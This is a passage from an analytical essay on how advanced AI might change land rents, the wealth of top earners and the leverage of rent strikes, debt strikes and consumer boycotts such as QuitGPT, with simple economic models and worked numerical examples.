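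In 2008 losses spread much further than the original borrowers' debts suggested. People with poor credit owed only a modest part of American mortgage debt, but banks and funds around the world had bought bonds that depended on their payments, often with borrowed money. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt in September. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. American share prices still fell by more than half between their 2007 peak and March 2009, which cost the wealthy far more than the missing mortgage payments did.

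Mass default can therefore threaten even people who get very little of their income from household rent and debt payments. But in 2008 the government rescued lenders while millions of borrowers lost their homes, and it could do the same if borrowers defaulted as part of a strike.

The wealthy can also do well while household payments fall, as they did after the crisis. Homeowners' mortgage interest fell 37%, from $514 billion in 2008 to $326 billion in 2015, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Low interest rates caused much of the fall and also raised the prices of shares and property. A strike would withhold payments from owners without raising the prices of their assets to compensate.

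### Why the richest are harder to reach

The wealthiest 0.1% of American households had $13.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds in early 2026, about 53% of their net worth. They held $265 billion of loans directly, or 1%. Their real estate was worth $1.9 trillion in late 2025, but that figure probably includes many homes they live in. Some of the property they rent out may be counted as business assets instead of real estate.

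Strikes can still affect the wealthy through their company shares, since some of these companies are banks and listed landlords. But *Top wealth in America* (Smith, Zidar and Zwick, 2023) finds that the concentration of share ownership rises sharply with wealth. For a founder whose fortune is almost all in one software company, h could be close to zero, well below the 3% to 10% average for the top 0.1%.

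The national accounts also exclude gains in share prices from income. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the shares and funds held by the top 0.1% rose in value by $2.03 trillion, more than the $1.97 trillion in rent and interest that all American households paid in 2025. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) links the rise in share prices to enthusiasm for AI. Counting that gain as income would roughly halve the share of the top 0.1%'s income that comes from household payments, to between about 1.5% and 5.5%.

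Such gains can disappear quickly. In the first three months of 2026, the same group's shares and funds lost about $350 billion, nearly half the total rent that the country's tenants pay in a year. Unlike a fall in share prices, however, a rent strike gives the rich someone to bargain with, because the strikers can offer to start paying again.

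## Whether advanced AI makes land and housing rents more or less important

Household rent and debt payments supply an estimated 4% to 13% of the top 1%'s income today, and advanced AI could move that share in either direction. Machines that did almost every job might make most goods cheap, but they couldn't make more land, so landowners might collect a growing part of what everyone else earns. Alternatively, AI companies might grow so much faster than rents that ordinary housing became a minor asset.

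### Why land might hold back an automated economy

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a post from an organisation that studies trends in AI, sets out the argument that land will eventually become the limit. AGI here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. The argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

**Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ**

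Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1 and measure how strongly output responds to each input. Companies can build more robots and factories, but the amount of land stays the same.

Suppose c is 0.05, technology does not change, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by ten. Output rises to only 8.9 times its previous level because the amount of land stays the same, and the wage for a given amount of work falls by about 11%. If c is 0.2, the wage falls by 37%.

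Better technology can outweigh this effect, and the post's author expects it may do so for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the main constraints, and AI systems could outbid people for the land used to grow food. The author guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The post appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch newsletter in which writers give their own opinions.

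The equation supports only part of the case for rising rents. In this model, landowners in a competitive market always receive the fraction c of output. If output grows 8.9 times, total land rent also grows 8.9 times, but it remains 5% of all income. Landowners' share grows only if machines are worse at replacing land than the equation assumes.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) relays a more extreme thought experiment, in which machines become so plentiful that they are free and their owners earn nothing from them. If those machines could also do everyone's job, wages would be close to zero too, and income would have to go to the owners of whatever was still scarce. Land would be an obvious candidate. The blog uses this scenario to test an argument, not as a forecast.

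### Why an ordinary house might gain little

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital, but they don't expect the typical homeowner to benefit much. An inexpensive house doesn't help anyone make computers, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich would compete for. Trammell and Patel imagine the very rich bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City.

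To support this, they compare the median American house, which costs $411,000, with pasture in Montana, which costs $920 an acre. The price of the house would buy about 447 acres of pasture, and a quarter of an acre would cost $230. Most of the price of an ordinary house must therefore come from the building or, in a city, from being close to other people. They expect both to matter less in an automated economy.

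About 5% of the world's income goes to land and other natural resources, though the figure is much higher if it includes urban land. Trammell and Patel see few signs of this 5% share growing, but they think it will approach 100% in the very long run if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. They and Epoch's author therefore broadly agree about the distant future, but it is unclear what will happen to ordinary housing before then.

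Trammell and Patel's point about the building is convincing, since it wears out and machines could presumably build a better one. Their point about nearness to people is weaker. Full automation would remove the need to live near a job, but people also want to live near relatives, friends and good schools, and Trammell and Patel don't estimate how much each of these adds to a city's rents.

A house that is a poor investment can still be expensive to rent. If total income grew tenfold while housing rents doubled, housing's share of income would fall by four-fifths, but tenants would pay twice as much.

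*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) questions an earlier step in their argument, that workers' share of income will fall to zero. This could happen if, for example, capital kept growing without limit, but every additional machine would then have to earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, the next machine must return at least 33%, however many machines already exist. If robots need land to work on, the return may fall below that level and investment will stop growing. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, and workers the rest.

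Albrecht is not writing about housing, but the difference between a small labour share and none matters a great deal for rent, because people who still earn wages can still pay landlords.

### A formula for total rent

Whether cheap machine-made goods push up rents depends on what people do with the money they save. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with three things to consume: an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. Total scarcity rent, meaning all the rent on the fixed good, is

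**p × S = (β/γ)(M − qX)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the rent on one unit of the fixed good, and S is the number of units, so p × S is the total rent.
- β is the weight people give to the fixed good, and γ is the weight they give to the basic resource.
- M is the total amount of the basic resource, which also serves as the unit for measuring prices.
- q is the price of one unit of the automated good, and X is how many units people buy, so qX is total spending on automated goods.

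Making the automated goods uses qX of the basic resource, which leaves M − qX for people to consume directly. People spend β/γ times as much on the fixed good as on the basic resource because of the weights they give to each. If β and γ are equal, they spend the same amount on both.

Suppose they are equal, M is 100, and automation cuts the price of the automated good from 1 to 0.25.

| | Price (q) | Quantity (X) | Spending (qX) | Total rent |
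|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy twice as much | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| People buy four times as much | 0.25 | 160 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy six times as much | 0.25 | 240 | 60 | 40 |

In the first row, people spend 40 on automated goods, 60 on the fixed good and 60 on the basic resource. The total of 160 is more than M because landowners also spend the 60 they receive in rent.

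The same price cut can therefore raise rent, lower it or leave it unchanged. Song shows that if everyone is alike, the result depends on how quickly people lose interest in more of the automated good. Roughly, if doubling what they have cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, they spend less on automated goods in total and rent rises. If the value falls by less than half, they buy so much more that rent falls. For example, people might soon have all the cheap clothing they want but keep finding uses for cheap computing.

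The model holds M fixed, which is a serious limitation for a theory of AI-driven growth. If automation also doubled M to 200, and people doubled their spending on automated goods from 40 to 80, rent would rise from 60 to 120. With M at 100, rent could rise only to 100, even if automated goods were free. The model also fixes the supply of the scarce good, so it suits land better than housing.

Song's paper is a preprint written with extensive help from generative AI, including on the algebra, and its human authors have not yet done a final check of the proofs. The formula above is simple enough to verify by hand, but the proofs that the economy always settles at a single price need more careful checking.

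### How land can stay expensive when rents lag

A landowner's wealth depends on the price of the land as well as the rent, and price and rent don't always rise or fall together. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, ask why real estate makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of 29 rich countries even though farming and other industries that need a lot of land have shrunk as economies have grown richer.

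In Hirano and Toda's model, young people save part of their wages by buying land from the old, so the price of land rises as fast as wages. Rents rise more slowly if technology improves faster outside land-intensive work and people can substitute other things for land, for example by building upwards. If land starts at 20 times its yearly rent, and wages grow by 3% a year while rents grow by 1%, the land will cost 36 times its yearly rent after 30 years. Hirano and Toda call such land overvalued because buyers pay more than all its future rents are worth today, counting on selling it to someone else.

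The result requires an elasticity of substitution above 1. This means that when land becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, builders cut their use of land relative to those inputs by more than 10%. Hirano and Toda cite estimates that are not far above 1: 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial buildings in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin.

Hirano and Toda do not discuss AI, and full automation would undermine their mechanism, because people would no longer have wages to buy land with. Rich owners of AI companies might buy it instead as a safe place to keep their wealth. But when savers can choose among several assets, the model determines only the total overvaluation, not which assets are overvalued, so shares in AI companies could be overvalued instead of land. If land kept its high price, its owners could be very wealthy while collecting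 little rent.

### Cheaper construction and zoning

In the earlier example, two identical flats rented for $1,000 at the edge of a city and $2,200 in the centre. If robots cut the monthly cost of building, financing and maintaining each flat from $900 to $300, the effect on the central tenant's rent would depend on where builders are allowed to build more homes. The rents below are invented for illustration.

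| New building allowed | Flats on the central site | Rent per flat | Land rent from the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before costs fall | 1 | $2,200 | $1,300 |
| None | 1 | $2,200 | $1,900 |
| At the edge only | 1 | $1,600 | $1,300 |
| In the centre too | 3 | $1,200 | $2,700 |

If zoning blocks all new homes, tenants compete for the same flats as before and the landowner keeps the whole saving. If builders can add homes at the edge, rents there fall to $400, and the central landlord has to lower the rent or lose tenants. If the central site can hold three flats, each tenant pays 45% less than before, while the landowner collects more than twice as much.

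Researchers disagree about how much zoning reform helps tenants. A 2023 study by Stacy and her co-authors examined whether allowing denser housing makes it more affordable. Four researchers associated with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, later criticised the study. In *Reply to “A Critique of an Urban Studies Article”*, Stacy, Freemark and Lo (2026) attribute the conflicting findings partly to differences in research design. Even if reform works well, robots that build cheaply won't help tenants much in places that don't allow denser housing.

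### Remote living and data centres

If nobody had to commute, people could move to places where land is cheap, as some remote workers already can. A reader's comment on Progress and Poverty, a blog about land and taxation, quotes a claim that remote work at first raised housing costs as well-paid technology workers moved to cheaper towns, especially in states such as Texas. The reader asks whether this must also have lowered prices in the cities they left. A blog comment is weak evidence, but both effects are plausible. Remote living may move land rent from one place to another more than it reduces the total.

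*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of proposals for taxing and sharing AI's gains, treats land as a complement to AI because data centres and factories need land. But the survey's own model leaves land out, and the scarce input becomes computers and robots.

An opinion article in Fair Observer argues that data-centre developers are short of sites with building permission near existing power lines, rather than land in general. Poleg, in *Intelligence Is Eating The World*, notes that Google has partnered with Blackstone, one of the world's largest landlords, to build data centres faster. But he expects technology companies to find ways around the scarcity of land and energy.

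Most of the demand for land from data centres may have little effect on tenants. If a developer paid $92,000 an acre for Montana pasture beside a power line, the land's price would have risen a hundredfold, but no one's housing rent would have changed. Data centres would compete directly with homes only where both could use the same site, though they might raise households' electricity bills.

### Total land rent and the rent households pay

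For strikes, the total rent matters less than who pays it, and Song's model also shows how the two can change separately. In the model, once people have bought their automated goods, each group's share of the land is a weighted average of its share of the remaining purchasing power and its share of land ownership. The two shares have equal weight when β and γ are equal.

Suppose tenants own no land and start with 60% of that purchasing power. AI then moves income from workers to machine owners, and the tenants' share falls to 20%. Meanwhile, total rent rises from 60 to 80, as it did when people bought twice as many automated goods.

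| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total land rent | 60 | 80 |
| Tenants' share of purchasing power | 60% | 20% |
| Tenants' share of land | 30% | 10% |
| Rent tenants pay | 18 | 8 |

Total land rent has risen by a third, while the part that tenants pay has fallen by more than half. Everyone else accounts for the other 72, including the value of using land they already own. In a real economy, these other users might be companies that want sites for factories and data centres, or rich people who want large homes in the best locations.

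These tenants pay less because they have been outbid and have much less space, whereas tenants in the zoning example paid less because builders could fit more homes on the same land. Real tenants also can't shrink their homes as easily as the model assumes, so they might give up other things and spend more of their income on rent.

Household payments could also grow. If tenants kept 60% of the purchasing power, as they might under a milder form of automation like the one Albrecht describes, they would pay 24 of the 80, up from 18. Tenants' incomes may therefore matter as much as the scarcity of land in determining whether landowners still depend on ordinary tenants.

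## Whether refusing to pay keeps its force when owners live on AI output

If AI leaves tenants with little money, a landlord who owns one block of flats will still need their rent, but a government that taxes AI companies may need very little from the tenants. A rent strike could then still put pressure on the landlord but no longer on lawmakers. Alternatively, a landlord who has grown rich on AI shares might ignore a strike that worries an elected mayor.

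### The same strike against a richer owner

Suppose, for illustration, that an investor gets 30% of her income from household rent and debt payments. Tenants and borrowers withhold half of what they owe her, and she later recovers 40% of the withheld money. By the earlier formula, she loses 0.30 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 9% of her income. If AI profits then raise her other income until household payments make up only 3% of the total, the same strike costs her 0.9% of her income.

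Her loss in dollars need not change. If her income rose from $1 million to $10 million and all the growth came from AI, the strike would still cost her $90,000. If the strikers would settle for $40,000, settling would still save her $50,000. But the richer she is, the longer she can hold out, and she may think it worth losing $90,000 to discourage her other tenants from striking.

The owner might also decide not to spend her AI profits on the dispute. In the hypothetical 100-flat building, a strike by half the tenants leaves the owner $55,000 a month short. If a company owns the building, its shareholders generally don't have to cover the shortfall, however rich they are, and they might let the bank take the building. The tenants would then have to bargain with the bank.

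The wealthiest Americans already depend little on payments from households, like the investor after her AI windfall. Rent and debt strikes therefore have only a little leverage over them, which they would lose if that dependence fell further.

### How much income might go to AI owners

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 people in an economy where robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. In the simulation, competition drives down profit on robots and data centres because other companies can build more of them. The lasting profit goes to owners of AI models, who charge more than the models cost to run. Wossnig sets this markup at a quarter of the value added by office workers and AI together, or about 13% of output. The markup roughly doubles if AI owners gain more power over prices, and approaches half of output if AI also takes over a growing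 share of production.

Workers end up with about 40% of income if automation creates no new kinds of work for people, and about 60% if new tasks roughly balance the lost ones. Unemployment settles between 10% and 20% in a balanced case but rises towards half the workforce in a bad one.

These figures depend on the pace of automation and the size of the markup, both of which Wossnig assumed rather than predicted. He notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money and that competition from freely available models could eliminate the markup. His model has no housing, lending or banks, so it can't show what would happen to rents or defaults.

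American output was about $29 trillion in 2024, and 13% of that is roughly $3.8 trillion. If the top 1% received half of this on top of their present income, and household payments stayed the same, those payments would fall from an estimated 4–13% of their income to about 3–9%. If AI owners collected half of all output, the range would be about 1.5–5%. Even this extreme case would change the position of the very rich less than it might seem to, because household payments are already a small share of their income.

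Where the owners live could matter more. In Wossnig's model, a foreign AI owner who reinvests all the profit ends up with about 70% of the country's capital, while one who spends it all on imports ends up with none. If that capital included housing, rent strikers might face an owner who could not vote in their country and lived too far away for them to picket.

### Governments that no longer need people's work

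Governments that gave in to rent strikes often didn't much need the rent. Britain's ministers collected almost nothing from Glasgow's tenements, but they needed the tenants to make munitions. South Africa's national government could afford to cover the township councils' losses, but the country's businesses depended on black workers. Much of the strikers' leverage over these governments came from their work, which full automation would make unnecessary.

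*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their populations partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the civil service and fight in the army. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would lose less by ignoring everyone else. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens.

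The argument also applies to the people who carry out orders. Some of Glasgow's police and Dundee's carters were unwilling to help with evictions in 1915. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictatorships need police and soldiers, who might refuse an order, and that AI could replace many of them. AI might also let a government predict a protest and stop it early, making it harder to gather a crowd outside a tenant's door.

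*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who holds power, for example by voting. Income from AI would weaken the first reason but would not directly remove the second, and the paper rejects the idea that people are bound to lose their influence.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for taxes on AI use, repeats the comparison with oil states and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. Tenants in a country like that might live comfortably but have no way to object if the government stopped this spending.

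Not all countries with oil follow this pattern. Drago and Laine use a richer and more unequal Norway as their picture of a good outcome. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that the effect of automation on households likewise depends on who owns the new profits. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, argues that leaders who face few political limits before they come to rely on resource money have little reason to accept them afterwards.

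This gives established democracies some reason for hope, but oil never replaced Norway's judges, police or civil servants. If AI replaced them, the people who now enforce limits on the government would have less power to do so.

### Who pays the rent when wages disappear

People without wages or savings can pay rent only if someone gives them the money. The most likely source is the state, which could tax AI owners and pay everyone an income. It could also send the housing part of that income directly to landlords, which would leave tenants with no rent money to withhold.

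Governments already pay some landlords directly. American housing vouchers do so, covering an average of more than 73% of the rent. In Britain, a landlord can ask for direct payment once a tenant on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, owes two months' rent. A two-month rent strike by these tenants could therefore lead the government to pay their landlords directly.

Suppose every tenant in the invented building had this kind of support, and 50 of the 100 went on strike.

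| Share of rent the state pays directly | Rent strikers withhold each month | Owner's monthly balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $75,000 | –$55,000 |
| 73% | $20,250 | –$250 |
| 100% | $0 | $20,000 |

Without direct payments, fourteen strikers are enough to leave this owner short of money. With 73% of the rent paid directly, it takes fifty.

When the government pays landlords directly, officials gain the power to withhold rent and tenants lose it. American housing authorities can stop paying a voucher landlord who fails to make required repairs. A government that paid most of a country's rent could demand lower rents from every landlord at once, and would have a financial reason to do so. Tenants would then have to pressure the government, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributes AI wealth gains economic leverage over the people who depend on that wealth. A government that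 disliked a strike could threaten the strikers' food money as well as their homes.

Tenants who live on state support can still strike successfully. Most public housing tenants in St. Louis lived mainly on welfare when they struck in 1969, but they could withhold rent because the money went to them first.

Long argues that landlords live on value their tenants produce at work, but tenants whose income comes from taxes on AI companies produce none of that value. In Marx's theory, machines pass on the value of the labour that built them but create no new value, so an economy that needed no labour would have no surplus value for landlords to take. Yet landlords would still collect rent and buy real goods with it. Engels's description of the tenant as a buyer fits this case better, because a buyer's money can come from anywhere. Strikers would still have leverage if they controlled the money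 and were hard to evict, but that leverage would no longer come from their labour.

If AI shareholders pay $100 billion in tax, the state gives it to tenants, and tenants pay it to landlords, the money has only moved from one group of owners to another. AI shareholders might therefore support lower rents to reduce the tax needed to house everyone. Employers gained in a similar way in 1915 from a rent freeze at landlords' expense.

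Debt strikes would face a different problem because lenders would make few new loans to people with no wages, so most strikers would be people who borrowed earlier. Collectors would have no wages to garnish, but the government could deduct old debts from the new income payments, as it already can from Social Security.

### Reasons the pressure might last

Full automation may never arrive, or may take many decades. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60% of income for more than a century, so in Wossnig's balanced case they would keep roughly that share. Most tenants would still pay rent from wages, and some could threaten to stop work.

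Bayraktar also compares two forms of partial automation. In one, AI replaces many low-skilled workers, retraining gets harder and few people own the profits, so household consumption falls. In the other, productivity grows faster, ownership is broader and consumption rises. A rough test using American data places the United States near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar calls the first case a stress test rather than a central estimate, so it is no reason to assume that most tenants will lose their wages.

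Landlords would remain a strong lobby because many of them have modest incomes and no AI fortune. If tenants lost their wages, these landlords would have good reason to demand government rental assistance like that provided during the pandemic. Their lobbying might help tenants keep their homes, but they would be unlikely to campaign for lower rents.

Elections are probably the best reason to doubt the pessimistic case. New York's tenants won a rent freeze in 2026 without withholding rent, and an unemployed tenant's vote counts as much as a landlord's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less as politicians came to depend on AI advice and risked less by reducing people's rights. That could happen, but only through a long series of political decisions, each of which voters could oppose while they still had the power.

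Clearing occupied homes would also still be expensive, at least until robots or cheap guards could do it. A landlord gains from an eviction when someone richer is waiting for the flat. If most people lived on the same state income, the next tenant could pay no more than the last, and the landlord would spend $4,000 on an eviction to get the same rent. This would protect strikers in ordinary housing, but not those living on a site that a data-centre developer wanted. An owner with no better use for the building might let the strikers stay and stop repairing it.

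### When wages fall before lenders are safe

Refusing to pay may put the most pressure on owners during the change to an automated economy, before they have moved most of their money out of housing and household debt. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers first. They cite economic modelling in which growth is fast enough to fund a basic income for everyone only once there are general-purpose robots, which they think are further away. Many people could therefore lose their salaries years before the state can afford to replace that income.

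Wossnig finds a similar gap in public finances. In his model, a government that promises everyone an income but collects only a 15% income tax builds up debt without limit. The income tax base also shrinks as wages disappear, so the government has to tax AI profits to pay for support.

The effect on banks could be serious. The bank in the earlier example has $100 of loans and $8 of its shareholders' money, and it recovers 60% of each bad loan. If 20% of borrowers lose their jobs and half of those stop paying, the bank loses $4, or half of its shareholders' money. If 50% lose their jobs and half of those stop paying, it loses $10 and fails. Landlords with mortgages as large as the one on the example building would be in trouble even sooner.

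Mass default would not be a strike unless the people in default made a common demand. But organisers would not need to persuade them to stop paying, which is usually the hardest part. Mass farm default helped bring about the foreclosure moratoriums of the 1930s. Governments would still need workers, taxpayers and voters at this stage.

Governments might rescue the lenders and leave the borrowers in debt, as they largely did in 2008. Borrowers would therefore have to agree on their demands before a rescue began, because a bank that has received public money needs their payments less.

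Tenants' demands would matter as much as their timing. Cancelling a year of arrears would help them once, but if their wages never returned, they would soon owe rent again and have less to bargain with. A legal limit on rents, a share in the ownership of their buildings or a right to receive housing support themselves would last longer. In Wossnig's simulations, a wealth tax reduces inequality less the later it starts, and each further delay weakens the effect more than the last. If tenants waited for full automation before seeking such protections, their landlord and government might no longer need anything from them.

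## Boycotting AI products as a replacement for payment refusal

If the wealthy come to live on AI profits instead of rent and interest, people could try to pressure them by refusing to buy AI services. Campaigners tried a version of this in 2026, when they asked people to stop using ChatGPT.

### Leaving compared with refusing to pay

Someone who cancels a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription owes its maker, OpenAI, nothing afterwards and can resubscribe at any time. In Granovetter's model, people who risk so little should need to see fewer others join a boycott before they do.

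But boycotters give up the rent striker's advantage of staying in the property. When they leave, the company can use the computing power they were using to serve other customers. Semafor's *Why OpenAI's slowdown isn't as bad as it looks* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's products as so popular that they were "essentially sold out". Boycotting a company in that position is like moving out of a building with a waiting list, which supports Long's ranking of boycotts below rent strikes.

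A ChatGPT user can switch to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini within minutes, so a boycott of OpenAI is easy to join, but it may only move money from one AI company to another. Boycotting the whole industry is much harder. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking and phones.

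### The QuitGPT campaign

Dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting President Trump, and that the immigration enforcement agency ICE screened résumés with a tool based on an OpenAI model. They took their strategy from marketing professor Scott Galloway, who argued that losing subscribers could alarm the stock market, and that a falling market might influence Trump.

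The campaign grew after a dispute over military AI at the end of February. Anthropic had asked for guarantees that the Defense Department would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

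QuitGPT's organisers first reported more than 17,000 sign-ups, then 700,000 pledges, and by early March more than 2.5 million participants. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the 700,000 figure. The 2.5 million figure includes people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media.

No independent count of cancelled subscriptions seems to exist. The best outside evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. It found that deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on the Saturday after the Pentagon deal, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The people who deleted it could still be a tiny share of its users, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that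 day and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude became the most popular phone app in the country, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, but he did not cancel the deal. The boycott probably contributed to this concession, but Anthropic's dispute had already drawn attention to the same issue. Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026) reports that technology workers were also asking their employers to keep their distance from government agencies. QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

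A company can't always tell why its customers are leaving. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already unhappy with ChatGPT's coding when he heard about Brockman's donation. OpenAI could learn his political reason only because it showed him a survey when he cancelled. Strikers avoid this problem by presenting their demands as a group.

### How much revenue a boycott could remove

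In April 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that about 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users paid nothing, according to WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026). By the autumn, about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, were paying, according to press accounts of an investor presentation cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

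OpenAI has started to earn money from free users through advertising. Its ad revenue had reached $3 billion a year by December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Even if all of that came from the nearly 1.1 billion people who don't pay, each brought in less than $3 a year, compared with $240 from a $20-a-month subscriber. A free user who leaves also saves OpenAI the cost of answering their questions. But OpenAI needs a large audience to attract advertisers and investors, so it would have reason to worry if very many free users left.

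These figures help to estimate the most QuitGPT could have cost OpenAI. The company's annualised revenue was around $25 billion in the spring, according to Semafor's unnamed sources. If all 2.5 million supporters had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 2.4%. If only 5% of them had been paying, as among ChatGPT users overall, it would have lost $30 million, or 0.12%. Either loss would be hard to notice in a company whose third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, according to an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

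Consumers now supply about half of OpenAI's revenue or a little less, according to unaudited statements by its executives. In April, Friar put the business share at 40%, double what it was in 2024. In September, she said that business and consumer revenue had become roughly equal by the middle of the year, according to CNA's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. By November, Brockman put the business share above half, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*.

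Anthropic depends more on businesses. Customers who spent at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). That figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, where half-year accounts are usually unaudited. It is an imprecise measure of business revenue, because the large customers include some "prosumers" (Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026)) and the other 26% must include many small firms. Reuters reported from a confidential draft that subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, about 17% of revenue (Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026)).

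Suppose a company gets half its revenue from consumers, and a boycott removes 10% of that half. The company loses 5% of its revenue (0.5 × 0.1). In the earlier formula, consumers' share of revenue takes the place of *h*, and *r* is zero because nobody owes the company for months when they didn't subscribe.

A boycott that cut OpenAI's revenue by 5% would cost it $2.5 billion a year, based on its annualised revenue of $50 billion in November. The company was already losing $10.9 billion a quarter on its operations, and it said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it could spend all of that, the boycott would shorten the time until the money ran out from about twelve quarters to a little over eleven.

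Investors could react long before then, so Galloway's theory deserves some credit. In the autumn, shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell after investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion they had estimated (Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026)). But the correction lowered the revenue figure by 29%, at least ten times the largest loss QuitGPT could plausibly have caused.

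### When boycotts work

Many successful boycotts do more damage to a company's reputation than to its sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Most companies didn't make concessions, but they were more likely to when the boycott attracted more media attention and when their reputation or sales had already been declining. King found his cases in newspapers, so he probably missed many boycotts that got no coverage, and the success rate for all boycotts may be lower.

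QuitGPT fits this pattern fairly well, since Altman promised changes during a week of intense coverage, before anyone could know what the boycott had cost. But attention can also bring a company new customers. In 2020, people boycotted Goya Foods because its chief executive had praised Trump. The marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, though the increase disappeared within three weeks.

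The same researchers found a very different result for Bud Light in 2023, when conservatives boycotted it over its work with a transgender influencer. Sales in the first three months of the boycott were about 28% lower than usual. Drinkers could pick up a similar beer from the same shelf, much as ChatGPT's users can switch to Claude. Many of Bud Light's regular customers also shared the boycotters' politics.

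### Tesla in 2025

In early 2025, protesters gathered outside Tesla showrooms and urged people not to buy its cars, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, was leading the Trump administration's cuts to the federal government. Tesla delivered about 1.64 million cars worldwide that year, roughly 9% fewer than the 1.79 million it delivered in 2024.

The boycott wasn't the only possible cause. Tesla stopped some production lines early in the year to introduce a new version of its best-selling model, Chinese companies offered strong competition, and a $7,500 American tax credit for electric cars ended in September.

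*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), a paper by Yale economists, tries to isolate Musk's effect by comparing Tesla sales in Democratic and Republican counties over time, so that a production delay affecting both equally would not distort the result. It estimates that Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 if Musk's politics had not driven buyers away. Rival makers of electric and hybrid cars gained sales. Most of that period came before the organised boycott, and many people avoided Tesla without joining any campaign, so the estimate is much too large to measure the effect of the boycott alone.

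Musk said in April 2025 that he would spend less time on government work, and he left at the end of May. The protests may have hastened his departure, though his temporary appointment was due to end around then anyway.

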